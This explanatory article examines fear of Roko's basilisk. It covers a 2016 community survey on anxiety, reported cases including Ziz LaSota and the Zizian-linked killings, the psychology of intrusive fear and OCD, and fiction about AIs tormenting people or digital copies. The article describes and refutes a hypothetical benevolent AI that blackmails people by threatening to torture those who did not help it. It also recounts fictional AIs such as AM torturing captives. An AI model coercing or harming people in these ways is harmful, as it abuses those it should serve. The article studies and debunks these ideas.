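In the survey, 1,606 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of these, 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, and 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes, "but only because I worry about everything". In total, 331 people, or about one in five, gave one of the two yes answers. Because the question covered any anxiety at all, this total could include people who had felt only a moment's unease.

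The next question was about the longest time that people had spent worrying.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of all 1,518 who answered | Share of the 804 who worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% | – |
| A few seconds | 237 | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| A day | 40 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Two or three days | 28 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
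| A week | 12 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| A month | 5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| More than a month, up to a year | 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Over a year | 5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Of the 804 respondents who had worried, 711 (about 88 per cent) stopped within an hour, and two thirds worried for a minute or less. The organiser wrote that 93.8 per cent of worriers stopped within an hour, but that figure is the share of all respondents, including the 714 who had never worried. Correcting the mistake roughly doubles the share of worriers who worried for more than an hour, from 6 per cent to 12 per cent.

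Ninety-three people had worried about the basilisk for a day or more, 25 for at least a week and five for over a year. The last figure is too small to rely on, since more than five people claimed to have read a story that doesn't exist. But a fear that lasts for months isn't absurd, so some of the five may have been serious.

Oddly, 804 people reported some worry, though only 331 had reported any anxiety. At least some of them must have thought that a few seconds of worry didn't count as anxiety. The word "worrying" is also ambiguous, since someone who spent an hour checking whether Roko's premises were sound could reasonably answer "an hour" and still deny having felt anxious. The available answers jumped from a minute to an hour, so anyone who had worried for ten minutes had to round up or down.

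How reassuring the results are depends on which of these figures is used. If all 93 people who worried for a day or more were among the 331 who felt anxious, 28 per cent of the anxious people worried for at least a day. Brief worry would still be the usual pattern, but lasting anxiety would be more common than the organiser's summary suggests.

Respondents also reported only their longest spell of worry. Someone who lay awake for an hour every night for a month might have chosen "an hour" or "a month". They weren't asked how bad the worry was, whether it disturbed their sleep or work, or what made it stop. A mild concern that occasionally returned for years would look worse in the table than three days of terror.

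### Who was worried at the time

Finally, people said whether they were worrying about the basilisk at that moment. Of 1,611 people, 29 (1.8 per cent) said yes and 60 (3.7 per cent) said yes because they worry about everything. Together they made up 5.5 per cent, compared with the 20.6 per cent who had ever felt anxious, so most people who had been anxious were no longer worried.

Even 5.5 per cent is surprisingly high. Someone who had worried for a single hour in the six years since Roko's post would have had only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being worried when they took the survey. Only 25 people had ever worried for as long as a week, so most of the 89 who were worried at the time could not have been worried for that long. The organiser suspected that the questionnaire had raised the figure, because by that point respondents had read the words "basilisk" and "worry" repeatedly. Others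 may have meant that the idea still bothered them now and then.

### Anxiety, OCD and autism

The survey also asked about mental health, which let the organiser examine whether the basilisk was just a "referendum on autism", a question one article had raised. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. The link was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders, and strongest for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which involves distressing, unwanted thoughts and repeated attempts to neutralise them. Respondents with schizophrenia were less likely to have worried, but there were very few of them.

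There is good reason to expect the link with OCD. "Thought-action fusion" is the belief that having a bad thought is as wrong as acting on it, or that thinking about a bad outcome makes it more likely. Hezel and colleagues note that studies have consistently found this bias in people with OCD. In the popular version of the basilisk, people are in danger because they have thought about it, which is almost exactly the same idea. *Obsessive Compulsive Symptoms Are Associated With Heightened Avoidance of Low-Probability, High-Aversion Threats* points to another likely reason. In an experiment with 78 undergraduates, those with more severe symptoms tried harder to avoid very unpleasant but unlikely threats, and the basilisk is a threat of this kind.

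Both groups' research suggests that a person with OCD may find the argument convincing because of how it feels to think about it, though neither group was studying the basilisk. That feeling is not evidence for the argument, and thinking about a future AI often or vividly does not make it more likely to exist or to punish anyone.

The survey cannot show that these conditions caused the fear. People reported their own diagnoses, and many probably had more than one. The answer "I worry about everything" nearly describes an anxiety disorder, so some link was almost guaranteed. People with OCD or anxiety may also notice and remember their worries better, and be more willing to admit them. The organiser compared groups at a single point in time and did not follow anyone from before they read the argument to afterwards.

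Readers also found several errors in the early files, including a group of people with an average age of 2.4, and ingres suspected that some charts comparing mental health between communities were "subtly broken". But the organiser published the data, so others can redo the calculations.

### Did fear raise money for MIRI?

Critics have sometimes accused MIRI of profiting from the basilisk, and the survey appears to offer some support for this. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, as were people who had ever worried about it. Those who gave the qualified yes were no more likely to have donated than those who said no.

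The amounts donated are less suspicious. Believers made up 5.1 per cent of respondents and had given about $6,600, around 5 per cent of all reported donations. Among people who had worried, the most common donation was ten dollars. Roko's AI demanded a person's entire disposable income, so a ten-dollar donation was probably not an attempt to appease it.

A simpler explanation is that people who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to give money to MIRI and to find the basilisk worrying. The organiser favoured this explanation but could not test it, since anyone worried about the basilisk is by definition worried about one kind of AI risk. Giving money to MIRI might also have given some people a reason to worry, because only donors were in danger in the original argument.

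These totals are also easy to distort. The organiser pointed out that nobody could have detected a respondent who claimed, as a joke, to believe in the basilisk and to have given MIRI $50,000. One such answer would have made the believers' total more than eight times as large.

The organiser was sympathetic to MIRI and thought any money it gained from the basilisk was far less than it lost through damage to its reputation. The survey doesn't establish that either. But Bensinger is still right that critics never cite a case of anyone using the argument to raise money.

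### Who was missing

The respondents were people who saw a link and chose to answer, not a random sample. The project began as market research for a website the organiser was building. Only 13.4 per cent of respondents regularly read LessWrong, while 63.7 per cent regularly read Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. More than four in five were male, their average age was about 28, and they had unusually high rates of autism, attention deficit disorder and depression.

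It isn't obvious whether such people would be more or less frightened than the general public. Many already accepted some of the argument's stranger premises, and they were unusually prone to several mental health conditions, but they also had easy access to the counterarguments. A 14-year-old who comes across the basilisk in a video may never have heard of decision theory and may not know anyone who can explain what is wrong with the argument.

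The people who were most frightened may also have been the least likely to take part. Anyone who had left these websites to avoid the subject would not have seen the survey, and someone still upset by the subject might have closed the page on reaching that section. The percentages therefore don't reliably apply to everyone who has heard of the basilisk. If five million people have read a full account of it, the survey does not show that a million of them felt anxious, or that 16,000 had a fear lasting more than a year.

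### Later surveys and polls of the public

There seem to be no published figures on basilisk anxiety since 2016. LessWrong's later surveys have been much smaller, with 186 people in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024, and their published results cover other subjects. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until January 2026. Its organiser was aiming for about 70 questions and cut even those on how people use chatbots. One user suggested asking whether an AI had ever talked people into a delusion, which would have measured a more common kind of harm.

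The only direct figures are ten years old. AI has become far more capable since then, which may make the basilisk's first premise feel more realistic to people who hear of it now, but nobody has measured whether more of them are frightened.

Polls of the general public are mostly about other dangers. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, 9 per cent named AI, about as many as named natural disasters, while 58 per cent named climate change. But people can expect AI to kill everyone without expecting it to single them out for punishment.

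The nearest thing to a poll on punishment is a late 2024 survey by the publisher Future, for its website TechRadar, which asked people whether they were polite to chatbots. About two thirds of the Americans said they were. Most of them thought it was the right thing to do, but 12 per cent said they wanted to be on the safe side if AI ever rose up against humanity. This is poor evidence of fear, because typing "please" takes little effort and the answer is an obvious one to choose as a joke. Even someone who meant it would be worried about having been rude to a machine that already exists, which is a more ordinary idea than Roko's and doesn't depend on his reasoning.

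## People who were badly frightened

The surveys counted frightened people but did not describe any of them. Only a few individual cases are on record, and most of the accounts are second-hand. These lose detail, and readers can mistake several accounts of one person for separate cases.

### What Roko wrote about himself

The most direct testimony is Roko's own. He left LessWrong after Yudkowsky deleted his post, but returned briefly a few months later to tell people not to spread the idea. "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas," he wrote. He even wished he had never seen the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. The IFLScience article *Roko's basilisk* quotes the end of his warning, where he said that anyone who still wanted to know more deserved what they got.

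Roko also regretted having the mental tools to inflict "large amounts of potential self-harm" on himself through a moment's carelessness. He apparently meant that merely thinking about certain ideas might have exposed him to a terrible punishment, not that he might physically injure himself. He admitted that the probability was small, but "not a very small one, mind you. More like 1/500 type numbers here".

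This is good evidence that he took the danger seriously and bitterly regretted learning about it. It is weaker evidence of terror, because he didn't mention nightmares, panic or lost sleep. Anyone who put the chance of extreme torture at 1 in 500 would have reason to regret learning about it, even if they felt calm.

The weak point is the number, which he gave no calculation for. It is about what someone would get by giving each of the nine premises a 50% chance of being true, and several of them are much less likely than that.

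### The person who had nightmares

In his original post, Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone could take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He replied that one person at SIAI had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares" and wished to remain anonymous.

Roko was an intern there, so he may well have heard about the nightmares from the person who had them. But his report is still a second-hand account of one case, and he had a reason to include it because it supported his argument. No account by the person themselves seems to exist.

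The articles that wrongly credit Yudkowsky with this sentence make the evidence look stronger than it is, because someone who sees the report credited to Roko in one place and to Yudkowsky in another will think that two people independently described such a case.

Yudkowsky himself mentioned psychological damage in his deletion notice. He ran the forum and knew the institute's staff, so people may have told him privately that they were upset. But he didn't say how many people he meant or what had happened to them, and one of them may have been the person with the nightmares. He also removed the post within four hours, too soon for anyone to know whether the distress would last.

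### The emails to RationalWiki

The best evidence that several people were badly frightened comes from David Gerard, an editor of RationalWiki. He said that LessWrong readers had emailed him because they were "obsessing and worried" about the basilisk and could not discuss it on LessWrong. They knew the idea was silly but still worried. Gerard started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk because he could not keep answering people one at a time.

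Gerard is a critic of LessWrong, so he had some reason to exaggerate. However, his account is more credible because the people he described did not believe in the basilisk, which doesn't fit RationalWiki's earlier joke that LessWrong users "really do believe" in it. He didn't say how many emails he received, but he said he had received none since starting the article. The article may have reassured people, or they may not have needed to write to him once they could read the counterarguments themselves.

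According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that a future AI couldn't reconstruct them. If so, they were frightened enough to consider acting. They had no need to, because the records people leave behind contain far too little information to reconstruct a mind.

Other people avoided the subject. In a discussion of the 2014 Slate article, one LessWrong user guessed that fewer than ten people believed in the basilisk and that somewhat more avoided it in case it was dangerous. The user thought Yudkowsky's reaction had made them cautious. The 2016 survey suggests that the guess about believers was too low, but the explanation for the avoidance is plausible.

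Gwern was more sceptical, and found it funny that people were so sure who was affected by the basilisk, and exactly how, when they "don't know any such people". This is a fair criticism of many journalists, but Gerard had heard from such people. Another user suspected that the "significant number" of victims was an urban legend, but said a few cases would be unsurprising because some people have OCD. A third replied that the ban made sense only if there were many victims, but the moderators could have imposed it because they overestimated the number.

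The basilisk badly frightened some people, probably more than two or three. Nobody can tell from these reports whether there were ten or several hundred.

### Ziz LaSota's different fear

Ziz LaSota is the best-known person to have described a fear of this kind. She studied computer engineering and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. A small group gathered around her, and outsiders call them the Zizians. They don't use the name, and they deny having a leader or even being a group.

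The New York Times reported in July 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. The newspaper quoted her blog, where she wrote that she came to believe she would be tortured "until the end of the universe" by "a coalition of all ..." if she persisted in trying to save the world.

This is first-hand testimony of an extreme belief, but the belief is almost the reverse of Roko's argument. Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to help it, while LaSota's AIs are hostile and punish people who do too much to stop them. Someone who took both threats seriously would expect punishment whatever she did, so neither threat could guide her behavior.

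LaSota's version fails for much the same reasons as Roko's. If people like her succeeded, there would be no hostile AI on Earth to take revenge. If they failed, the hostile AIs would already have won and would gain nothing by torturing their former opponents. She also could not have known what all the unfriendly AIs would agree on.

The quoted sentence describes a belief she reached at some point, but not how long she held it or whether anyone around her shared it.

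### The killings and the court cases

Six people have died in violence that the authorities or journalists have linked to the Zizians, and two of the dead were associates of the group. No court appears to have reached a verdict on any of the killings.

The first death followed a dispute over rent in Vallejo, California. Some members of the group were living on Curtis Lind's land and had allegedly stopped paying him. Lind said that several people attacked him in November 2022, stabbing him many times, and that he then shot two of them. One, Emma Borhanian, died. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, because California law can hold people responsible for a death that results from their crime. Their trial is due to start in January 2027. Lind would have been an important witness, but he was stabbed to death in January 2025. Prosecutors have charged another associate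 of the group with killing him, and allege that the motive was to stop him from testifying.

Richard and Rita Zajko died at their home in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter with murdering them. The Associated Press journalist Ramer reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that authorities do not think she acted alone.

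Three days after Lind's death, the Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont. He and one of its occupants, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the shooting that followed. The driver, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to charges over Maland's death and could face the death penalty if convicted. In July, the VTDigger reporter Keays (2026) wrote in *‘Substantial concerns’* that Youngblut's lawyer had questioned whether the officers' accounts were accurate. In September, the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and said she would supervise the sharing of evidence herself, according to Keays (2026) in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. She set another hearing for 23 November.

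LaSota has been in custody since February 2025. She is charged federally in Maryland with possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, and she has pleaded not guilty. Fenton (2026) reported in November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she will represent herself in that case. Neither that charge nor the state charges that followed her arrest are for killing anyone.

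Calling the basilisk the cause of this violence would be wrong. Prosecutors allege that Lind was murdered to silence him as a witness, and the earlier fight with him followed a quarrel about rent. The Vermont shooting began with a traffic stop. LaSota's fear of unfriendly AIs would not explain any of these events and, if anything, gave her a reason to stop trying to save the world.

The group had many other unusual beliefs and habits. LaSota thought that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting interests. Members reportedly practised a form of sleep deprivation, which can itself make people paranoid. They also interpreted timeless decision theory as requiring them to resist blackmail and other perceived wrongs at any cost. This interpretation seems more likely than the basilisk to lead to violence, although nobody has shown that it did. It is also a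 poor reading of the usual advice about acausal blackmail, which is to ignore the threat and carry on with life.

The basilisk may have contributed to LaSota's belief that everything she did had enormous consequences. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, and very many other people have heard of the basilisk without hurting anyone.

### An old fear in new language

RationalWiki suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The basilisk then becomes a familiar story about an all-powerful judge who knows what people did and punishes those who knew what was asked of them but didn't do it.

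Beth Singler examined this resemblance in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, using the forum's reactions and other online writing. She treats expectations about a future superintelligence as an example of "implicit religion", a term for commitments that work like religious ones among people who don't consider themselves religious. She finds this striking because the communities she studied want to perfect human reason and often treat religion with contempt. Her references include two Reddit threads from 2015 with titles about slaying the basilisk or revealing its flaw, so people were evidently still writing their own refutations five years after Roko's post.

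Singler's comparison helps explain why the basilisk feels familiar to people who grew up with stories about hell, but it doesn't show how many of them were afraid. Religious people also usually have help that LessWrong readers lacked. A Christian who is terrified of damnation can talk to a priest, confess, or hear that God forgives people. Roko's AI doesn't forgive anyone, and for five years the forum's moderators discouraged users from discussing it.

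Research suggests that the idea of hell makes people less happy. Azim Shariff and Lara Aknin (2014) found that people were happier in countries where belief in heaven was much more common than belief in hell. This could have many explanations, so they also ran an experiment. People who had just written about hell reported less happiness and more sadness than people who had written about heaven or an ordinary day. The experiment measured only a brief change in mood, so it is weak evidence about lasting fear.

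Leaving a religion doesn't always remove its effects. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared people who were religious, people who had never been religious and people who had given up their religion. In several countries, those who had given up their religion fell between the other two groups in some attitudes and behaviour, a pattern the psychologists called "religious residue". Such residue may be one reason some former believers still fear hell long after they stop believing in it.

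### Rejecting an argument and still fearing it

People often feel afraid of things they know are harmless. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues (1986), people watched sugar go into two clean bottles, then chose which one to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide." They knew both contained sugar, but many were reluctant to drink from the bottle marked as poison.

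The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) calls this kind of automatic reaction an "alief", to distinguish it from a belief. One of her examples is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but they tremble because they can see the long drop below. An engineer's report on the strength of the glass may not stop the trembling.

A refutation of the basilisk can change what someone believes, but a vivid picture of torture can still frighten her. She may then wonder whether she is still afraid because she secretly knows the argument is right. But the fear is a reaction to the picture, and she would probably have felt it even if the argument had been much weaker.

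Finnish psychologists found something similar among atheists. Marjaana Lindeman and colleagues (2014) asked people to read aloud sentences that dared God to do terrible things, such as drowning their parents, and measured how much they sweated. Atheists described the task as less unpleasant than religious people did, but they sweated about as much. Because such sentences could be upsetting even without God in them, the psychologists also tested similar wishes that did not mention God, and atheists reacted more strongly to the dares.

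Strong feelings can also make an idea seem more likely. A LessWrong user who considered the existence of hell ludicrously improbable found that it felt more probable after he read the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The sermon describes hell powerfully but gave him no evidence that it exists. RationalWiki makes the related point that people find it hard to treat a tiny probability as negligible once they have a frightening story to go with it.

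It also matters whether people meet the idea before the counterarguments. Another LessWrong user compared a strange new idea to a species that arrives on an island where nothing eats it. The idea can spread through someone's mind before she hears any counterarguments, which may then seem dull and complicated by comparison. In 2010 the moderators made this worse by deleting the counterarguments along with everything else.

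Yudkowsky's warning not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in detail may also have backfired. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. They rang it more than once a minute on average. When they were later told to think about the bear, they thought about it more often than people who had not first tried to suppress the thought. A reader who tries never to think about the basilisk will probably find that it keeps coming back, which is a normal effect of suppressing a thought and doesn't mean that an AI has singled her out.

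### Scrupulosity and OCD

For some people this becomes an illness. Scrupulosity is a form of OCD in which people are tormented by the fear that they have sinned or done something immoral. A standard questionnaire, the Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity, has separate scores for fear of sin and fear of God's punishment. The seventeenth-century preacher John Bunyan described what sounds like a severe case. For months he fought an unwanted urge to "sell" Christ, and when the words "let him go" passed through his mind, he was convinced he had committed an unforgivable sin.

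In the 1970s, the psychologists Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva asked people without OCD about unwanted thoughts, and about four in five reported having some, often on the same subjects as patients' obsessions. Rachman later argued that a passing thought becomes an obsession when someone gives it great personal importance, for example by deciding that it reveals a wicked character or puts somebody in danger. The popular version of the basilisk encourages people to make this mistake.

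The fear then persists because of what people do to relieve it. Suppose Laura is afraid of the basilisk and reads a good refutation. She feels better for an hour, until she wonders whether she understood it or whether there is some version it doesn't cover. She reads it again, looks for other refutations and asks a friend to confirm that they are right. Each time, she learns from the relief that the thought was an emergency and that checking saved her, so the next doubt feels just as urgent. Avoiding the word "basilisk" or making small donations just in case would have the same effect.

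This can happen to Laura even if every refutation she reads is correct. She wants complete certainty, which nobody can have about the distant future. She isn't certain of avoiding many more likely dangers either, such as road accidents, but she doesn't spend her evenings researching them.

The 2016 survey's link between OCD and worry about the basilisk fits this explanation, as does Gerard's description of people "obsessing" over an idea they knew was silly. But nobody knows whether his correspondents had OCD, and intelligent people without any disorder can also spend a bad week worrying about a strange idea.

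### AI in delusions

A delusion differs from an obsession in that the person is convinced it is true, and counterarguments make little difference. People with OCD usually suspect that their fear is excessive, even while they feel driven to act on it. Patients have included the latest technology in their delusions for centuries. James Tilly Matthews, whose doctor described his case in 1810, believed that a gang was controlling his mind with a machine called the Air Loom, which used gases and magnetism.

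Since 2025 psychiatrists have paid much more attention to delusions about AI. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues (2025) at King's College London looked at more than a dozen cases from news reports. Some people thought a chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it had revealed a great truth to them. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, so the chatbot was probably not the only cause.

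In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that would be more than half a million people. But these conditions are fairly common, and the figure does not show how many of these people would have been well if they had never used a chatbot.

These reports mostly concern people who became too attached to a chatbot or too impressed by it. No published case report seems to describe a patient whose main problem was fear of Roko's Basilisk. Some cases may have gone unreported, because a doctor might record the fear as anxiety or OCD. Still, the clinical literature gives no reason to think the basilisk is a common cause of mental illness.

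### What has helped people

No one has tested a treatment specifically for fear of the basilisk. The closest evidence comes from OCD treatment. In exposure and response prevention, a therapist helps the patient gradually face a feared thought while resisting the urge to check, seek reassurance or make amends. In a trial of 122 adults by Edna Foa and colleagues (2005), about 62 per cent of those who started the therapy improved substantially, compared with 10 per cent of those who took a placebo. Certain antidepressants also help many people with OCD.

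A therapist might ask Laura to write "Perhaps a future AI will punish me, and I can't be certain that it won't" and then cook dinner without looking anything up. The aim is for her to learn that the anxiety fades by itself and that she can leave the question open. A LessWrong user once jokingly proposed a similar "rejection therapy" in which people shout insults meant to provoke every imaginable god and superintelligence, then notice that nothing has happened. Someone with severe OCD would do better to start with a milder exercise and a therapist.

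RationalWiki's advice to frightened readers is mostly sensible. It tells them that other people have been through the same distress and calmed down. It recommends spending time with reasonable people, talking about other subjects and possibly avoiding philosophers for a while. It also points out that nobody is obliged to live by a decision theory, so a person made miserable by one can stop using it. It suggests seeing a therapist, since therapists are used to treating anxieties that the patient already knows are unreasonable.

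The counterarguments are worth reading carefully once, since some people are afraid only because they have never heard them. Those people often recover quickly, and the emails to Gerard stopped after he started an article containing the counterarguments. If the relief keeps wearing off and someone rereads the same refutations every night, a better refutation is unlikely to help. Asking a chatbot is also unlikely to help, because it will keep reassuring her even after her questions have become a compulsion.

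A person who can't sleep or work because of the fear should see a doctor. They can describe it as an intrusive worry about being punished, and don't need to explain acausal blackmail. Anyone who becomes certain that an AI is already watching them or giving them orders, or who thinks about suicide, needs urgent medical help.

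## How fiction about AI and suffering frightens

Someone who has rejected the basilisk argument but still fears it is probably reacting to the image of endless torture. Roko wrote that the future might be "a living hell" for some donors but did not describe what would happen to them. Fiction writers have described such torture in much more detail, and their stories frighten people who know that none of it happened. Comparing Roko's post with these stories helps show how much of the fear comes from the argument and how much from the image.

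### Victims who cannot die

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" appeared in a science fiction magazine in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award the next year. In the story, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an enormous underground computer to run the fighting during a third world war. The American machine becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, names itself AM and kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman. At the start, AM has kept these five alive inside itself for 109 years to torture them.

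AM wants nothing from them except revenge. The narrator, Ted, explains that people gave the machine the ability to think but nothing to do with it. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, he also mentions "the innate loathing that all machines had always held" for their makers. *Neuroscience in Fiction*, written by a neuroscientist for Scientific American, calls this the hardest part of the story to accept, because a conscious machine with no emotions might not want to do anything at all. The objection is reasonable but hardly weakens the horror, since readers can imagine being at AM's mercy without knowing why it hates people.

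AM keeps the five half-starved, and one of them becomes convinced there is canned food in ice caverns a hundred miles away. They struggle there through a hurricane and an earthquake and find the cans, but have nothing to open them with. Benny, a brilliant scientist whom AM has turned into something like an ape, attacks another man, Gorrister, and starts to eat his face. Ted realises that AM prevents them from killing themselves but can't stop them from killing each other. He kills Benny and Gorrister with a spear of ice, Ellen kills the fourth man, and Ted kills Ellen. AM turns Ted into a soft, slow creature without a mouth, so that he can never escape in the same way, and alters his sense of time to make his suffering last longer.

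Ellison saw the killings as an act of kindness and evidence of a "spark of humanity". The ending is bleak partly because Ted suffers forever for a generous act.

Much of the effect comes from how Ted tells the story. Encyclopedia.com's study guide, *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, points out that readers have only his account, so they are stuck in his mind as he is stuck in AM. He insists that AM has never tampered with his mind, which gives readers good reason to suspect that it has. Ellison also has Ted list several stages of the journey, such as "the cavern of rats" and "the path of boiling steam", without saying what happened in them.

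Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) puts far more people in a similar position. Its civilisations can record the minds of the dead and run them in simulated worlds, and some use this technology to create hells. Prin and Chay, two academics from an alien species, break into their own people's hell while still alive. According to Gizmodo, they want to come back and testify that it exists because their politicians deny it. Prin gets out but has to leave Chay behind. Letson (2010), in *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks*, notes that even a simulated death offers no way out.

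Banks describes hell in disgusting detail. Prin and Chay hide near a mill built partly from the bodies of the condemned, whose nerves run through its bearings so that every turn of the wheel hurts them. But Chay's story depends more on hope than on gore. She goes mad and decides that the world outside hell was an illusion. The rulers of hell try to cure her because she will suffer more if she has something to hope for. Later they make her an angel who can permanently kill one prisoner a day. Like Ted, she sees death as a mercy. Brody (2011), in *SURFACE DETAILS by Iain M. Banks*, quotes her remark that "real death is a blessing in Hell".

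The people who run these hells have a motive that AM lacks. A politician of Prin's species argues that the living need "the threat of punishment in the afterlife" to behave. This is closer to Roko's reasoning than anything in Ellison's story, since the torture is meant to influence what people do beforehand. But the politician has living citizens to deter, with more born every year, whereas Roko's AI would have nobody left to influence. An empty hell would frighten the citizens just as well if they believed in it, and Yudkowsky made the same objection to the basilisk.

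Abigail Nussbaum, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, complained that Banks avoids asking why a civilised society would run such hells, or which crimes it would punish with them. Banks does give money as one reason. Veppers, the richest man in another civilisation, owns the land that houses the computers for about 70 per cent of the hells, and the contracts have helped to make him rich. When he wants to get out of them, he secretly arranges an attack on his own estate, which destroys the hells. Banks's victims therefore have a way out, unlike Ellison's Ted, although it depends on the schemes of people they will never meet.

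### Copies as servants and prisoners

In "White Christmas", a 2014 special of Charlie Brooker's television series *Black Mirror*, people cause terrible suffering without hating anyone. A "cookie" is a digital copy of a living person that has all their memories and believes it is the original until someone explains. A woman named Greta has one made of herself to act as her personal assistant. When the copy refuses to work, a technician called Matt makes her live through six months in a few seconds, alone and with nothing to do, and she then agrees to work. Brooker started with a comic idea about someone who puts a mind into a toaster, then realised it was a nightmare.

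Another character, Joe, seems to have spent five years with Matt in a remote cabin. Joe gradually admits that he killed a man and abandoned a little girl, who froze to death. He turns out to be a copy too, and Matt has been interrogating him for the police, who will use the confession to convict the real Joe. An officer then speeds up the copy's world so that 1,000 years pass there every minute, and leaves a cheerful Christmas song playing on a loop on the radio. At that rate, one day outside would last 1.44 million years for the copy. The copy smashes the radio, but it immediately reappears.

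The numbers are frightening because the officer only has to change a setting, whereas AM devotes itself to tormenting five people. Brooker said of Joe's punishment that "he did and he didn't" deserve it. The copy deserves it even less, because he only remembers the killing, which another man committed.

This one is the most like the basilisk's of these punishments, because a simulated copy suffers for what the original did. But the police could copy Joe while he was alive, whereas Roko's AI would have to reconstruct people from the records they left behind. The real Joe is in a cell and feels nothing that happens to the copy. Viewers usually pity the copy without imagining themselves in danger.

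The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, depicts suffering without a torturer. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first usable recording of a human brain, which scientists make in 2031. The courts decide that the man they recorded, Miguel Acevedo, has no right to restrict its use, so anybody can copy it and put it to work. The article describes which tasks the copies do well and how soon they wear out. Every copy wakes up thinking the scan has just happened. Together the copies have lived more than 150 billion years, and Acevedo came to wish that all of them could be deleted.

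Nothing in the article is graphic, and its fictional editors find nothing in it upsetting. In the Hacker News discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader cites the statement that copies "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours" as an example of torture hidden in bland jargon. Readers of the story have to imagine what happens to a copy that isn't docile, and what a docile copy is like after those thousands of hours. The title comes from a similar case, in which engineers spent decades testing image software on a photograph of a model, Lena Forsén, without her consent and eventually against her wishes.

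Many readers argued about whether anyone could copy a brain, and a year later qntm published an essay, "'Lena' isn't about uploading". In the MetaFilter discussion of that essay, *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), two people admitted that they had missed the parallel with the way companies treat workers now. Another wrote, "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." Someone else thought that some good science fiction is speculation about the future, and that "Lena" could be both speculation and a comment on the present. Because of the parallel with work today, even a reader who is sure that nobody will ever upload a mind has a reason to find the story disturbing.

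### A cheerful prison

*The Amazing Digital Circus*, an animated web series by the artist Gooseworx, has brought Ellison's idea to a much younger audience. The pilot appeared in October 2023. According to YouTube, it had more than 350 million views a little over a year later, and 22 per cent of the 350 Americans aged 14 to 24 in a 2024 survey had heard of the series. The last episode opened in cinemas in June 2026.

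Gooseworx described the series as Ellison's story with "the aesthetic of an 'I Spy' book", a kind of picture book in which children hunt for hidden objects. Looper's *The Amazing Digital Circus' Inspiration Is A Deeply Disturbing Story* also quotes her as saying that the AI in charge is not "a living embodiment of hate" like AM but "a fun-loving wacky little guy".

SF Encyclopedia's entry *Amazing Digital Circus, The* summarizes the whole plot. A woman finds herself in a world that looks like a toy box, with the body of a jester and no memory of her name. She tries to pull off a headset that isn't there. The ringmaster, an AI named Caine whose head is a set of false teeth, renames her Pomni and keeps inventing games for her and the other captives. Anyone who spends too long looking for an exit goes mad and turns into a monster, which Caine shuts in the cellar.

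Caine wants the captives to enjoy themselves and to like him. When none of them votes for him as their favourite character, he offers them a fake way out. Later he decides they are ungrateful and becomes a tyrant. In the finale they learn that they are copies made from brain scans and have no bodies to go back to. One of them cannot bear it and becomes a monster. But Caine repents and gives up some of his power, and the rest decide to make a good life where they are.

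The series gets much of its effect from the mismatch between its appearance and its subject. Caine censors the captives' swearing, so they can't even curse about their situation. Luke Lerdwichagul, one of the producers, said the show "gets dark pretty quickly", but that the darkness isn't really the point and the show has lessons about accepting where you are. A critic for Bloody Disgusting sees it as horror about growing up alongside generative AI.

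Caine resembles Roko's AI more than AM does, because he means well and hurts people anyway. Unlike Roko's AI, though, he hurts people who are in front of him and whose approval he still hopes to win. In both the finale and "White Christmas", a copy discovers that she will never return to the life she remembers, but Pomni has friends and an AI that is willing to change.

### How the stories compare with the basilisk

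Roko's AI has good intentions, which is unusual for a fictional villain. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* contrasts them with the malice of AM, HAL, Skynet and several others. The table compares the popular version of the basilisk with the five stories.

| Work | Why people suffer | Is the reader a target? | Does it matter who knows? | What is the reader asked to do? | If the premise is false, is it still frightening? |
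|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Hatred | No | No | Nothing | Yes |
| *Surface Detail* | Deterrence, cruelty and profit | No | Only to the characters | Nothing | Yes |
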